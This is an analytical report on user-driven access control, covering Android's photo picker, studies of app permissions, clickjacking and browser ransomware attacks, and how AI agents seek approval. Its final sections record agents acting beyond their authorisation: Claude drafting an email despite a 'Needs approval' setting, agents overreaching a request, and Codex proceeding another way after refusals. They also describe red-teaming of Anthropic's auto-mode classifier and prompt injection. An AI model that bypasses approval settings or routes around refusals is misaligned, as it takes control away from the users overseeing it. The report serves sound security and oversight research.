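Losing location data was a more serious problem. On the Google Issue Tracker, developers described apps that need a photo's location. ODK Collect gathers data in the field, komoot plans hikes and bike rides, and iNaturalist records sightings of plants and animals. The developer of NoFilter, an app for sharing places to take photographs, wrote that almost nobody could upload photos after the switch to Android's picker. The original poster had tried every relevant permission, but none made the picker return a location. According to one commenter, Google had closed the request as "Won't fix".

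Some developers went back to older choosers. The komoot team returned to an earlier picker, and iNaturalist let users choose between a file browser and Google Photos. The original poster found that an older chooser returned GPS data without requiring the permission for photo locations, so the new picker's strict default had led some apps to use a method that could reveal a photo's location without the user noticing.

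The switch also affected developers who had not chosen a picker. NoFilter's developer first suspected a bug in Expo, a third-party framework. A web developer found that a form accepting only images opened the photo picker in Chrome on Android 14, while one accepting any file let the user take a new photo and kept its location. The same developer reported that the picker had removed the letters for north, south, east and west from the coordinates but left the numbers. If so, it also protected privacy poorly, because anyone reading the file could narrow the location to four points.

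The Play policy made the dispute more urgent. The developer of a form-filling app, whose users might add dozens of photos at a time, had returned to an older method that relied on the broad photo permissions, and feared losing those permissions because the app was not a gallery. Others called the policy anticompetitive and organised complaints to the European Commission for November 2024. These views came from developers who had lost a feature, and an app could still apply for broad access by showing that the picker was technically insufficient. But several of them asked for a way to let users decide whether to include the location, which is compatible with the picker's purpose.

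Google added that choice in August 2026, fifteen months after the compliance deadline. Its representative Mishaal Rahman called the missing location data a "common pain point" for developers. Snapseed, a photo editor, was the first app to support the option, according to Android Authority.

Google has been adding other missing features too. Android Authority (2025) described the picker as arguably too simple compared with Android's older file picker, and reported that an update in August 2025 brought some improvements. *Android's Photo picker may finally fix its biggest missing feature* (Android Authority, 2026) reported code for a camera shortcut in test versions of Android, and in August Android Authority also found code for basic photo editing. These features would let users take a new picture or crop an existing one without leaving the picker, so developers would have fewer reasons to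 build their own pickers.

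## How much access can follow from a user action

Google's policies are based on the assumption that most apps can work with the photos, contacts and locations that users share while using them, and that only a few need standing access. The main evidence comes from the 2012 paper by Roesner and colleagues, who examined popular Android apps and surveyed people about what they expected apps to do.

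### The audit of 100 Android apps

The researchers examined permissions for the camera, microphone, location, calls, text messages, contacts and calendar in the 50 most popular paid apps and the 50 most popular free apps on 3 November 2011. For each permission an app requested, they went through the app's menus until they found a feature that used it, then judged what kind of access the feature needed. They recorded 143 accesses.

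| What the access was for | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something the user had just done, such as pressing a record button | 89 | 62% |
| A task that could run on a schedule, such as a regular backup | 11 | 8% |
| A feature that needed permanent access | 12 | 8% |
| Something unrelated to the app's main function, such as advertising | 11 | 8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 14% |

Only 62% of the accesses followed directly from a user action, but Roesner and colleagues concluded that 91 of the 100 apps needed no other kind of access. The 23 scheduled and permanent accesses all came from the other nine apps. An app that replaces the phone's text messaging, for example, may need to receive new texts, read old ones and look up the senders in the user's contacts.

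The figure of 91 also depends on ignoring the last two rows of the table. Ignoring advertising is reasonable, since an app can do its job without it. Ignoring the unknown accesses is harder to justify, because a search through an app's menus is more likely to miss features that run unseen than features that the user starts. Some of the 20 could therefore have served background features, in which case more than nine apps would have needed access without a user action.

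Roesner and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the nine. Three apps needed access only at times or places that the user could set in advance, so a schedule gadget would be enough for them. Another showed private information on the home screen but didn't need to read it, so it could embed a display drawn by the calendar or messaging app, though its developer would have less control over the design. That left five apps, so the paper's figure of 5% describes what apps would need on a redesigned system. Based on the same audit, user actions alone would have covered 91% of apps, and the researchers do not describe building a schedule gadget.

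The results also varied by resource. All 14 microphone accesses followed a user action, as did every camera access with a known purpose. Only about half of the 43 location accesses did, with GPS and network location counted separately. All 11 accesses unrelated to an app's main function were to location. None of the five accesses to incoming texts followed a user action.

There appears to be no modern replication of this audit, so nobody knows whether 5% is still about right. The audited apps are now 15 years old, and the audit did not cover access to photos or files, the main use of system pickers today.

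Researchers at the University of Maryland came closest to repeating the earlier work in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*. They selected 150 of the most downloaded free apps of June 2016, excluding games, and ran them with software that logged the user's actions and the app's use of sensitive resources. They checked whether each use followed a related user action or served the screen's main purpose, as location does on a map.

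Apps used the microphone, camera, calendar and stored media almost entirely in this way. They used contacts, location, texts and calls both interactively and in the background. They used Bluetooth, account details and information about the phone's state mostly in the background, and between 31 and 43 of the 150 apps used each of these. Roesner and colleagues' audit had not included these three resources, so it may have overstated how often user actions are sufficient.

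The Maryland researchers recorded what apps did, which may be more than the apps needed. Many of the background uses of location they examined had no obvious reason, and when apps read contacts in the background, it was mostly to load or synchronise the list in advance. The study therefore gives no figure comparable to the 5%, but it supports the earlier finding that user actions cover cameras and microphones much better than location.

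### What people expected apps to do

Users might not mind an app having standing access that it doesn't need, so Roesner and colleagues ran two online surveys to find out. They asked 139 people about the clipboard. The most common answer, given by more than 40% but less than half, was that apps could read it only when the user pasted something. In fact, apps could read it at any time.

In the other survey, the researchers showed 186 people screenshots of real Android apps that used the camera, used location or sent texts. They asked whether an app could use the resource before the user pressed the relevant button, and whether it should be able to. On average across the three resources, most people thought apps could not do this, and even more thought they should not be able to. Answers about access after the button press followed a similar pattern.

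People were less concerned about location. Most thought that apps could get it regardless of what the user pressed, though they believed the opposite about the camera and texts. Most still wanted a button press to control access to location, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggested that people might find the consequences of unwanted photos or texts easier to understand.

Two questions dealt with standing access. The first described an app that shows a reminder when the user reaches a chosen place. 69% of participants recognised that the app needed permanent access to location, but only 59% thought it should have that access. The second described an app that sends a text after a missed call. Android let this app send texts at any time, but 62% of participants believed it could do so only after a missed call, and 74% thought it should be limited in this way. Many participants therefore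 accepted an app acting on its own, but expected the system to confine it to the task they had set up.

These surveys are better evidence of what people believed than of what they would choose. About four in five participants were men, and all had chosen to take an online survey. They were also judging screenshots, so they lost nothing by saying an app should have less access. Someone whose weather app stopped updating might answer differently.

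The Maryland researchers later surveyed 961 people using two invented apps. When participants had seen someone click a related button, 90% expected the app to use the resource. This fell to 72% when the app only displayed a notification, and to 25% when nothing on the screen indicated the use. Participants who had seen the app use the resource after a click were no more likely to expect it to do so later in the background. This is a problem for first-use prompts, because a single answer covers both the use after a click and later use in the background.

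People may expect an access without being comfortable with it. In *User Comfort with Android Background Resource Accesses in Different Contexts*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2018) showed 2,198 people an invented dating or ride-sharing app and varied when and why it collected data. People were most comfortable when the app collected data after a related click. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about a third as large when it collected data whenever something changed, such as the phone's location, even while the app was off the screen. As in 2012, people were more comfortable with access to their location than to their texts.

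The purpose also mattered. When only the app or its developer used the data, 43% were comfortable, compared with 25% when the app passed it to an analytics or advertising company. A tap on a system-drawn button does not distinguish between these uses.

### Access that no click sets off

The five remaining apps from the 2012 audit had to respond to things that somebody else did or that happened elsewhere on the phone. A text can arrive at any time, so a messaging app or virus scanner has to be ready before the user does anything. The audit also included software that intercepts an outgoing call and sends it over the internet. In that case the user does act, but by dialling in a different app.

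Scheduled grants do not solve these cases. They suit tasks with a predictable trigger. In the audit, they would have covered 11 of the 23 accesses that did not follow a user action. Even the missed-call app from the survey could use them only if the system's schedule gadget offered missed calls as a trigger, as well as times and places.

A schedule also limits when an app has access, but not necessarily how much data it can collect. A backup app that runs every 12 hours still reads everything it backs up, and a weather app that checks the phone's location every hour can build a record of the user's day. The user has agreed to the timing, but may not have thought about what the accesses reveal together.

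Navigation starts with the user's tap and ends on arrival, so it needs only session access, though that access must continue while the phone is showing something else. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* allows an app to keep using location in this way without permission for background access, if it is continuing something the user started and stops as soon as the task is complete. The app has to stop on its own because Android has no obvious way to detect that the journey is over.

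For texts and call records, Google relies on a different user choice, the selection of a default app. With some exceptions, an app can request these permissions only if the user has made it the phone's default for texts, calls or assistance, and it has to stop using them when the user switches to another. This is standing access, but the user's choice has a fairly clear meaning, since anyone who chooses a new messaging app expects it to receive messages. The rule also keeps the number of apps with access small.

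Some background access is unnecessary once the system offers something narrower. Two of the 150 apps in the Maryland study monitored incoming texts only to catch a registration code. Google now directs developers to a service that gives an app its own verification message without access to the user's other texts. From 27 January 2027, Google will also no longer let apps run a continuous location service just to detect when the phone enters or leaves an area. Developers can use Google's Geofence API for this instead. The result is close to a scheduled grant based on place, except that the app defines the area rather than the user setting it through a system-drawn control.

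Automation is the hardest case because the user may not know in advance what the software will need to access. Google lets AI-driven personal assistants apply for access to the whole address book, and gives "Send an email to" as an example command. The user names one person, but the assistant has to search all the contacts to find that person. Google is stricter about Android's accessibility interface, which lets one app read and operate the screens of others. Its policy prohibits apps from using the interface to plan and carry out actions on their own.

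### Picker adoption and partial access since 2020

Broad permissions were still common when the current pickers arrived. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) found that about 60% of the iPhone apps it examined declared the photo library permission. In a survey for *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 81.6% of participants remembered a photo permission request from an app they had used often in the past year, and 54.7% remembered one for contacts. These figures don't show how many of the apps could have used a picker instead.

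There is little evidence on how many apps have switched to pickers. 9to5Google's *Google is pushing more Android apps to use the new photo picker* said the picker "hasn't seen very wide adoption", but gave no count. There also appears to be no published figure for how many apps gave up broad photo access after Google's deadline in May 2025. That figure would help check the 2012 audit, because developers now have to explain why a picker is not enough.

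It is too early to measure the effect of the newer policies. Google has postponed both its contact picker and location button rules by three months, to 27 January 2027. In August 2027, it plans to extend its core-functionality test to apps that edit contacts or connect to other devices on the local network.

Even less is known about how people use partial access. No published study appears to measure how many users share selected photos or contacts instead of everything, how many items they choose, or how often they change the selection. The closest is the field study in *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024), in which Prange, Knierim and colleagues monitored the permissions on 132 people's Android phones for two weeks and asked them about changes. Their software supported Android 8 to 12, so the study did not cover the partial photo access introduced in Android 14.

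Participants mainly withdrew permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions that an app did not need for its main purpose. They often withdrew several in a short time. Most participants were young Europeans, and Android may have made some of the changes automatically. Still, the results suggest that people cut back access when doing so causes them little inconvenience. If the same is true of partial access, which nobody seems to have tested, people may limit an app that works well with a few photos but give all their photos to one that is awkward to use that way, whether or not it deserves more trust.

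Standing access can also grow after the user has agreed to it. In *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, Akanji, Egele and Stringhini compared successive versions of 2.24 million Android apps. In 17% of them, an update added a permission from the same group as one the app had already requested. Users who had granted the earlier permission would see no new prompt. A security app allowed to read texts for login codes could therefore gain permission to send texts. The 17% is based on the permissions apps requested, so it does not show how many users had granted the earlier one.

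The researchers also ran a monitoring tool on one phone for 96 days and recorded 23 such additions in 13 apps. Similarly, an app with permission to read photos can add access to videos in an update. Android's settings have only one switch for both, so a user can't withdraw access to videos without also withdrawing access to photos.

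## How apps can trick users or exceed a user-driven grant

An app can enlarge a grant the user has already made through an update that adds a permission. It can also exploit the moment of granting by breaking one of the three conditions for treating an action as permission: that the user performed the action, understood what it would share, and shared no more than the task needs. Even when all three conditions hold, the app can misuse what it receives.

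### Clickjacking and forged input

In clickjacking, a malicious app or website gets the user to click a sensitive button that belongs to another program. The click is real, but the user thinks it is for something else. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, describe three ways to do this:

- The attacker hides the button or covers part of it, for example by laying an invisible Facebook "Like" button over one that offers a free iPad.
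- The attacker hides the real mouse pointer and draws a fake one somewhere else.
- The attacker puts the button in place just before an expected click, such as the second half of a double-click.

Huang and colleagues tested these tricks on people they recruited online, using harmless imitations of the real buttons. One page showed a fake pointer and played a loud video advertisement with a "skip this ad" link. As participants moved the fake pointer to the link, the real pointer moved over a button that allowed access to their webcam. On this page, 31 of 72 people clicked the button, compared with 4 of 68 on a page without the trick. The table shows how well some of the defences worked.

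| Attack | Clicked without a defence | Defence | Clicked with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake pointer over a "skip" link | 31 of 72 | Freeze the screen when the real pointer comes within 20 pixels of the button | 3 of 72 |
| Window that appears during a double-click | 43 of 90 | Ignore clicks for 250 ms after the window appears | 2 of 91 |
| Window that appears during a double-click | 43 of 90 | Ignore clicks until the pointer has entered the window from outside | 0 of 88 |

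Access control gadgets already had a delay, and the system drew the real pointer over them, but showing the real pointer may not be enough on its own. When researchers stopped a page from hiding the real pointer, 12 of 72 people still clicked the webcam button, because the page could draw a second pointer that attracted more attention.

Each defence makes the interface a little worse. Delays have annoyed users of browser dialogs, and freezing the screen interrupts whatever else is on it. The researchers also tried darkening everything around the button, but they found it jarring and it brought no measurable benefit. Facebook opened a confirmation window when it suspected clickjacking. That adds a prompt, and an attacker can use the same double-click to trick people into clicking through it.

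Phones have no pointer to fake, but apps can still misdirect a user's taps. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) found that an Android app can open another app's screen with an animation that leaves that screen almost invisible. In an example from TU Wien, a player taps bugs in a game while the taps land on a browser. Android's older defences miss this because they look for something covering the sensitive screen, and nothing does. All 20 participants in a user study missed at least one version of the attack. The researchers judged 76.3% of 99,705 apps vulnerable but found none that used the trick. They showed that it worked on Android 15, before Google introduced the location button in Android 17.

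An app can forge input without the user doing anything. In *User Interface Toolkit Mechanisms for Securing Interface Elements*, Roesner, Fogarty and Kohno (2012) built an Android app that clicked on its own advertisements. The technique worked with three advertising libraries, and a dishonest developer could use it to earn more money. ServiceOS, the system behind the gadget prototype, prevents this by accepting input only from physical devices.

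That rule works only if devices don't fake user input. Phones ask the user before opening a data connection over a charging cable. Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues (2025), in *ChoiceJacking*, built a cheap charger that faked the user's approval and then read pictures and documents from the phone. The attack worked on every device they tested, from eight manufacturers. All but one of the affected companies acknowledged the problem and began working on fixes.

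### What the browser vulnerability count shows

Roesner and colleagues expected gadgets to remove 61 of 70 browser vulnerabilities: 36 of 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of 26 in Firefox (96%).

| Type of vulnerability | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of user data | 19 of 21 | 18 of 18 |
| Using up the user's resources, such as filling the disk with downloads | 10 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Clickjacking | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
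| Faked user actions | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmful content passed between apps | 0 of 6 | 1 of 2 |

Most of the benefit comes from the rule that a site gets nothing until the user acts. Clickjacking and faked actions account for only 12 of the 61, although much of the gadget design exists to prevent them. Without those protections, attackers could get around the rule, so the protections matter more than the count of 12 suggests.

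The 70 vulnerabilities were about a ninth of the 631 that the researchers collected. Memory errors, failures to check input and other ways of escaping a site's isolation, which gadgets don't address, made up 61% of the Chrome vulnerabilities and 71% of the Firefox ones. The count also weights every bug equally, so it doesn't show how much harm gadgets would prevent.

"By design" means that Roesner and colleagues assumed the new system would have no bugs of its own. They did not count two Chrome leaks among the 61 because a programmer could repeat the same mistakes in a form-filling gadget. Later systems have had such bugs. According to Red Hat's *Bug 2485249 (CVE-2026-11258)* (2026), a flaw in Chrome's file access feature let an attacker bypass access control after persuading the user to make certain gestures.

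Lists of software bugs also leave out cases where everything works as intended but a person misunderstands it.

### Genuine buttons that mislead the user

The EROS Trusted Window System, an earlier research system, let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons. It relied on the pointer to display a short text with a button's true function when the user pointed at the button.

Roesner and colleagues tested this arrangement in their survey of 139 people by giving some buttons labels that contradicted the pointer's text. They found that 61% of participants did not notice the pointer's text. Of those who did, only 44% noticed any contradiction, or about 17% of all participants. The attack succeeded in 87% of trials, which suggests that accurate pointer text offers little protection when a misleading button label is easier to see. Mentioning the pointer's text in the instructions to about half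 the participants made no significant difference.

Even when the system draws the whole button, the app controls everything around it. Roesner and colleagues describe a tic-tac-toe game that uses real location gadgets as its circles, so a player who places a circle also shares their location. Another game might tell the player to "Push Ctrl-V to win the game!" and receive the clipboard's contents when they do. The researchers concede that gadgets may make such tricks easier than prompts do, because a prompt at least interrupts the game.

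They reply that attackers can abuse prompts too, and that people learn to click through them. They also argue that a developer who disguises a gadget shows clear malicious intent and risks legal action. A developer whose app collects locations under a broad permission is harder to accuse, because the user agreed to that permission.

In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, participants played a game in which they clicked buttons as fast as possible for a chance to win $100. Some of the buttons had smiley faces or words such as "great" on them. An ordinary webcam permission dialog then appeared as the next target, with nothing hidden or altered, and 69 of 71 people clicked "Allow". The prize encouraged them to hurry, and some may not have cared about granting access. Still, the prompt gave almost no protection once people had become used to clicking whatever appeared.

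The delays and freezing described above don't solve this problem. In another version of the game, with a fake pointer and a "Like" button, the share of people who clicked the first time their pointer reached the button fell from 92% to 1% under the strongest set of defences. But 45 of 71 people still clicked it eventually, many after moving the pointer around it for several seconds. Huang and colleagues did not try to stop people from clicking a button they had seen properly.

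With gadgets, an app gains less access from a successful trick, which is the strongest argument for them here. The tic-tac-toe game gets one location for each circle, whereas a prompt may give it ongoing access. This advantage is smaller with Apple's and Android's location buttons, which grant access for a whole session.

Other defences address the misunderstanding more directly, at a price:

- **Limits on the number of buttons.** Chrome allows only three working elements for the same resource on a page, which would spoil a board made of nine. But an attacker needs only one button.
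- **Checks on the surrounding text.** AUDACIOUS looks for misleading words near a gadget, but a picture or the rules of a game can mislead without using any suspicious words.
- **A prompt that describes the operation.** AWare's extra prompts stopped nearly all attacks of this kind in the laboratory, but users had to make more decisions.

User-driven access control doesn't protect someone who has installed a fake version of a well-known app. Roesner and colleagues left this case out of their design because a user who believes the app is Facebook may intend to give it a photo.

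### Selecting a whole folder

Even a user who understands an action correctly can grant too much access, because the system offers no narrower option or the app asks for more than it needs. For example, Chrome and related browsers let websites request access to a folder through the File System Access API. Once the user agrees to let a site change a folder, the site can change every file in it and its subfolders for the rest of the session without another prompt.

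*RøB* (Oz, Aris and colleagues, 2023) showed that a website could use this access to act as ransomware, encrypting people's files and demanding payment to restore them. The site might pose as a free photo or video editor. It only has to persuade the user to choose a folder and agree to the prompts, without exploiting a browser bug or installing anything on the computer.

The browser blocks some sensitive folders, such as those that contain the operating system or the browser's own data. In the researchers' tests on Windows, macOS and Linux, it also blocked the Documents, Desktop and Downloads folders, but it allowed access to any folder inside those three and to the whole of Pictures, Music and Videos. The blocklist therefore protects the computer better than it protects the user's own files.

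The test site could also encrypt files on external drives and in folders shared over a network. When it encrypted a folder linked to cloud storage, the cloud service replaced its good copies with the encrypted ones. People using Google Drive, OneDrive or Dropbox could restore earlier versions, but those using iCloud or Box's individual plan could not. None of the five antivirus programs tested detected the attack.

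The study shows what a site could do with a folder, but not how many people would grant access to one, because the researchers tested on their own machines, without participants. Check Point's *When AI Invents the Attack* suggests how a site could make the request seem natural. The company's demonstration site offered to improve a photo, then asked the user to choose a folder for the results. In Chrome on Android, the user could select the folder that holds the phone's camera pictures. Check Point, which sells protection against malicious websites, had found no evidence of criminals using the technique.

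A tool like this needs one photo to read and one place to save the result. Ordinary Open and Save dialogs would provide both, so the request for a folder is already excessive. The browser can't judge that, because a code editor makes the same request for good reasons. Browser makers and users have several ways to reduce the risk:

- **Offering no folder access.** Mozilla considers the API harmful because it doubts that users can give meaningful consent to it. According to Can I use's *File System Access API*, neither Firefox nor Safari supports it. Their users avoid the risk but can't use web-based editors that work directly on local files.
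- **Clearer dialogs.** Oz and colleagues designed prompts that explain the danger of ransomware. These depend on people reading them, and they would also appear on harmless sites.
- **Monitoring after the grant.** Oz, Aris and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware over Modern Web Browsers*, describe a detector that monitors how sites use the API. It recognised ransomware of this kind with over 99% accuracy and stopped it before any files were lost. A site that only copied private files would behave differently, so this figure says little about theft.
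- **Choosing an empty folder.** Check Point recommends this for unfamiliar tools, along with regular backups. An empty folder gives the site somewhere to save its results and nothing to damage, but the user has to think of it.

### Selecting too many photos, and pressure to share everything

Photo pickers carry a milder version of the same risk. The app decides how many photos the user may select, even if its task requires fewer. An app that needs one portrait could invite the user to pick their fifty favourites. The user would have chosen each photo, and the app could keep all fifty. A lower limit set by the system would prevent this, but it would also hinder apps that print albums.

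Over-selection is still much less serious than the problem pickers were meant to solve. *PhotoSafer* (2018) reported that 82% of 200 leading free Android apps could read every photo on the phone. A developer who wants that much data gains more by pushing the user to grant full access instead of using the picker.

*Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes two tactics that could push users to grant more access than they chose. Nagging is repeatedly asking for something optional. Forced action is requiring or strongly encouraging people to do what the developer prefers, such as accepting permissive sharing settings. A photo app might nag by asking for full access every time it opens, or force action by refusing to continue when the user shares only ten photos. Developers can also write their own explanations of why they want a permission. *SCOPE* (2026), which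 examined 600 apps, notes that researchers knew little about how often these explanations manipulate people.

Pressure works better when people don't know how much they are agreeing to. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) cites a survey in which 33% of participants did not realise that approving a first-use prompt also covered all later use, although they had used Android for five years on average. According to the paper, the share is probably much higher among people with limited literacy. The paper also describes how predatory loan and gambling apps use lasting access to collect data for coercion and fraud.

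The system can remove some of the pressure by hiding the user's choice from the app, as iOS does when it reports full access to an older app that can read only a few photos. The app can't detect the refusal and ask the user to reverse it, but it also can't explain why photos seem to be missing. Google Play requires apps to make a reasonable effort to work for people who refuse broad access, but this rule depends on enforcement, and "reasonable" is vague enough to allow some nagging.

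### Harm after a correct grant

A picker limits which data an app receives, but it doesn't control what the app does with that data. Even if the user knowingly shares only one photo, the app can publish it, sell it to an advertiser or keep it for years. Roesner and colleagues excluded this problem from their design.

They mention two partial remedies. In the first, the developer would list the internet addresses the app may contact, and the system would enforce the list without showing it to the user. This would limit an attacker who takes over an honest app, but a dishonest developer could put their own server on the list.

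Information flow control tracks data as it moves between programs and restricts where it can go. A photo editor could then open a picture without being able to upload it. This is harder to apply to an app whose purpose is to send pictures elsewhere. The system would have to determine which destinations the user intended, and it could not control the copies once they arrived.

The chosen item can itself be dangerous, which is why gadgets would have removed none of the six Chrome vulnerabilities involving content passed between apps. A user who pastes text with a hidden script did choose the text and the destination, so no check on the click would find anything wrong. AI agents face a similar danger from prompt injection, in which a document the user correctly selected contains text that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction.

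Apps can defend themselves by checking what they receive, but each one has to do so correctly for every format it accepts. Least privilege limits the damage when those checks fail. If a malicious spreadsheet takes over a program that can reach only that spreadsheet, the attacker can steal little else. This protection weakens as the user gives the program more files, particularly if the program keeps access to them after each task.

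## How AI agents ask for approval today and how well it works

An AI agent often needs access to files, messages and several online accounts to carry out a single request. If a user asks it to arrange a trip to the airport, it may read the calendar, search the user's email, compare rides, book one and notify a colleague. Each step is a tool call, an operation the agent requests from other software, and the system could show a permission prompt for each.

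Software can't always make these decisions without the user. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that receives a message asking for details of a family reunion. The sender could be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. An agent could face dozens of unclear cases like this a day.

Agent makers handle tool calls in three main ways. With per-action approval, the agent stops before an action and the user allows or denies it. With automatic review, a model checks the action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. With standing rules, the user decides in advance which kinds of action the agent may always take, must ask about or may never take. Products often combine these. For example, in the developer tools of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a rule that denies a tool applies even in a mode that skips all prompts.

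### Walkthroughs of five commercial agents

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compares 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: the Claude chatbot, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser. Roesner was also the first author of the 2012 paper on access control gadgets.

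In late May and early June 2026, the researchers set up each agent in a clean environment. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then asked the agents to do tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated the tasks under each permission setting, and tried to withdraw the access.

Four of the five agents relied at least partly on frequent prompts. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that needed permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, they could not set any permissions for the remote browser, and the agent opened Gmail without asking.

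The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking the user, even with "Needs approval" selected. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the operation as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

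The user had chosen a setting that was supposed to show a prompt, and nothing on the screen showed that a model had made the decision instead. The only way to prevent this was to block the tool completely. An unwanted draft does little harm, though, and the researchers had asked for one, so their request could arguably count as permission, much as a tap on a photo does. The chatbot's explanation is also weak evidence of what happened inside a system the researchers could not inspect.

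Michael and Roesner could not withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder after granting it. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. As far as they could tell, users could end the access permanently only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. Claude can read, edit and delete files in any connected folder, according to Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, which advises people to keep financial records and passwords elsewhere.

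Codex had a clearly labelled setting for automatic review, which was off by default. When turned on, it covered every tool in the session, so a user could not have a model review file edits while still approving emails personally.

The 21 proposed systems did more to reduce the user's work. Six let people write rules in ordinary language, five predicted the rules from the request or its context, and one learned from a user's earlier decisions. Twelve enforced permissions through fixed code or the user's own answers, which is more predictable than having a model judge each action. But only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed. None of the 21 combined low user effort, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

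### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably safe and deserve approval, so these rates don't prove that people are careless.

The company also ran an experiment in which the right answer was clear. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people getting used to clicking "approve".

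The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers may be more careful with their own code, though they also see far more prompts in a working week.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said prompts defeated the purpose of working faster because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

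People seem to overestimate their own attention, since 47.7% reported reading carefully but only 13.6% caught the dangerous command. The comparison is loose because the studies involved different people and Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media. Salerno and colleagues also thought their respondents had probably become more careless than they admitted.

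People check some prompts more carefully than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost everyone was more willing to grant read-only access. Two-thirds were less likely to approve something that didn't fit the task, but to judge that, they have to know both what the task was and what the command does.

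Even a carefully considered answer may not have the effect the user wants. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. For example, someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may also want to stop it from getting the password any other way.

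### Automatic review in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a check by a classifier, a model that sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. It works as follows:

1. Tools that only read or search can run without a check, as can actions that the user has allowed through a sufficiently narrow standing rule.
2. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control.
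3. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage examines what the first has flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps malicious instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate check scans the results for prompt injection before the agent reads them.

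In Anthropic's original tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. The email draft in Michael and Roesner's walkthrough raised the same question of how much a general request authorises, though with much less at stake.

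Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, far more than the 1,053 testers did. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Another 110 commands got past both. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to defeat the classifier with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it.

Other results are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they were doing. In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only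 0.09% succeeded on average when the company's latest models ran without auto mode's safeguards, so the result mainly reflects the models' own resistance.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these comparisons, but it does not present auto mode as equal to careful human review, and it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its evidence supports only the conclusion that automatic review catches more than people do when they have stopped paying attention.

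The products have changed since Michael and Roesner tested them. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Anthropic says the modes in Claude's browser extension are now named "Manually approve", "Automatically approve" and "Skip all approvals". These labels make it clearer when a model is reviewing actions.

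The settings for connected services are still confusing. Anthropic lets organisations choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each type of action. A setup note for developers, makandra's *Claude*, says that "Needs approval" effectively grants permission when auto mode is on. If so, a user could choose "Needs approval" and never see a prompt.

### What happens when people write standing rules

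A standing rule could save users from answering the same question repeatedly, but it has to be narrow to be safe, and developers often write very broad ones. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost as much. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

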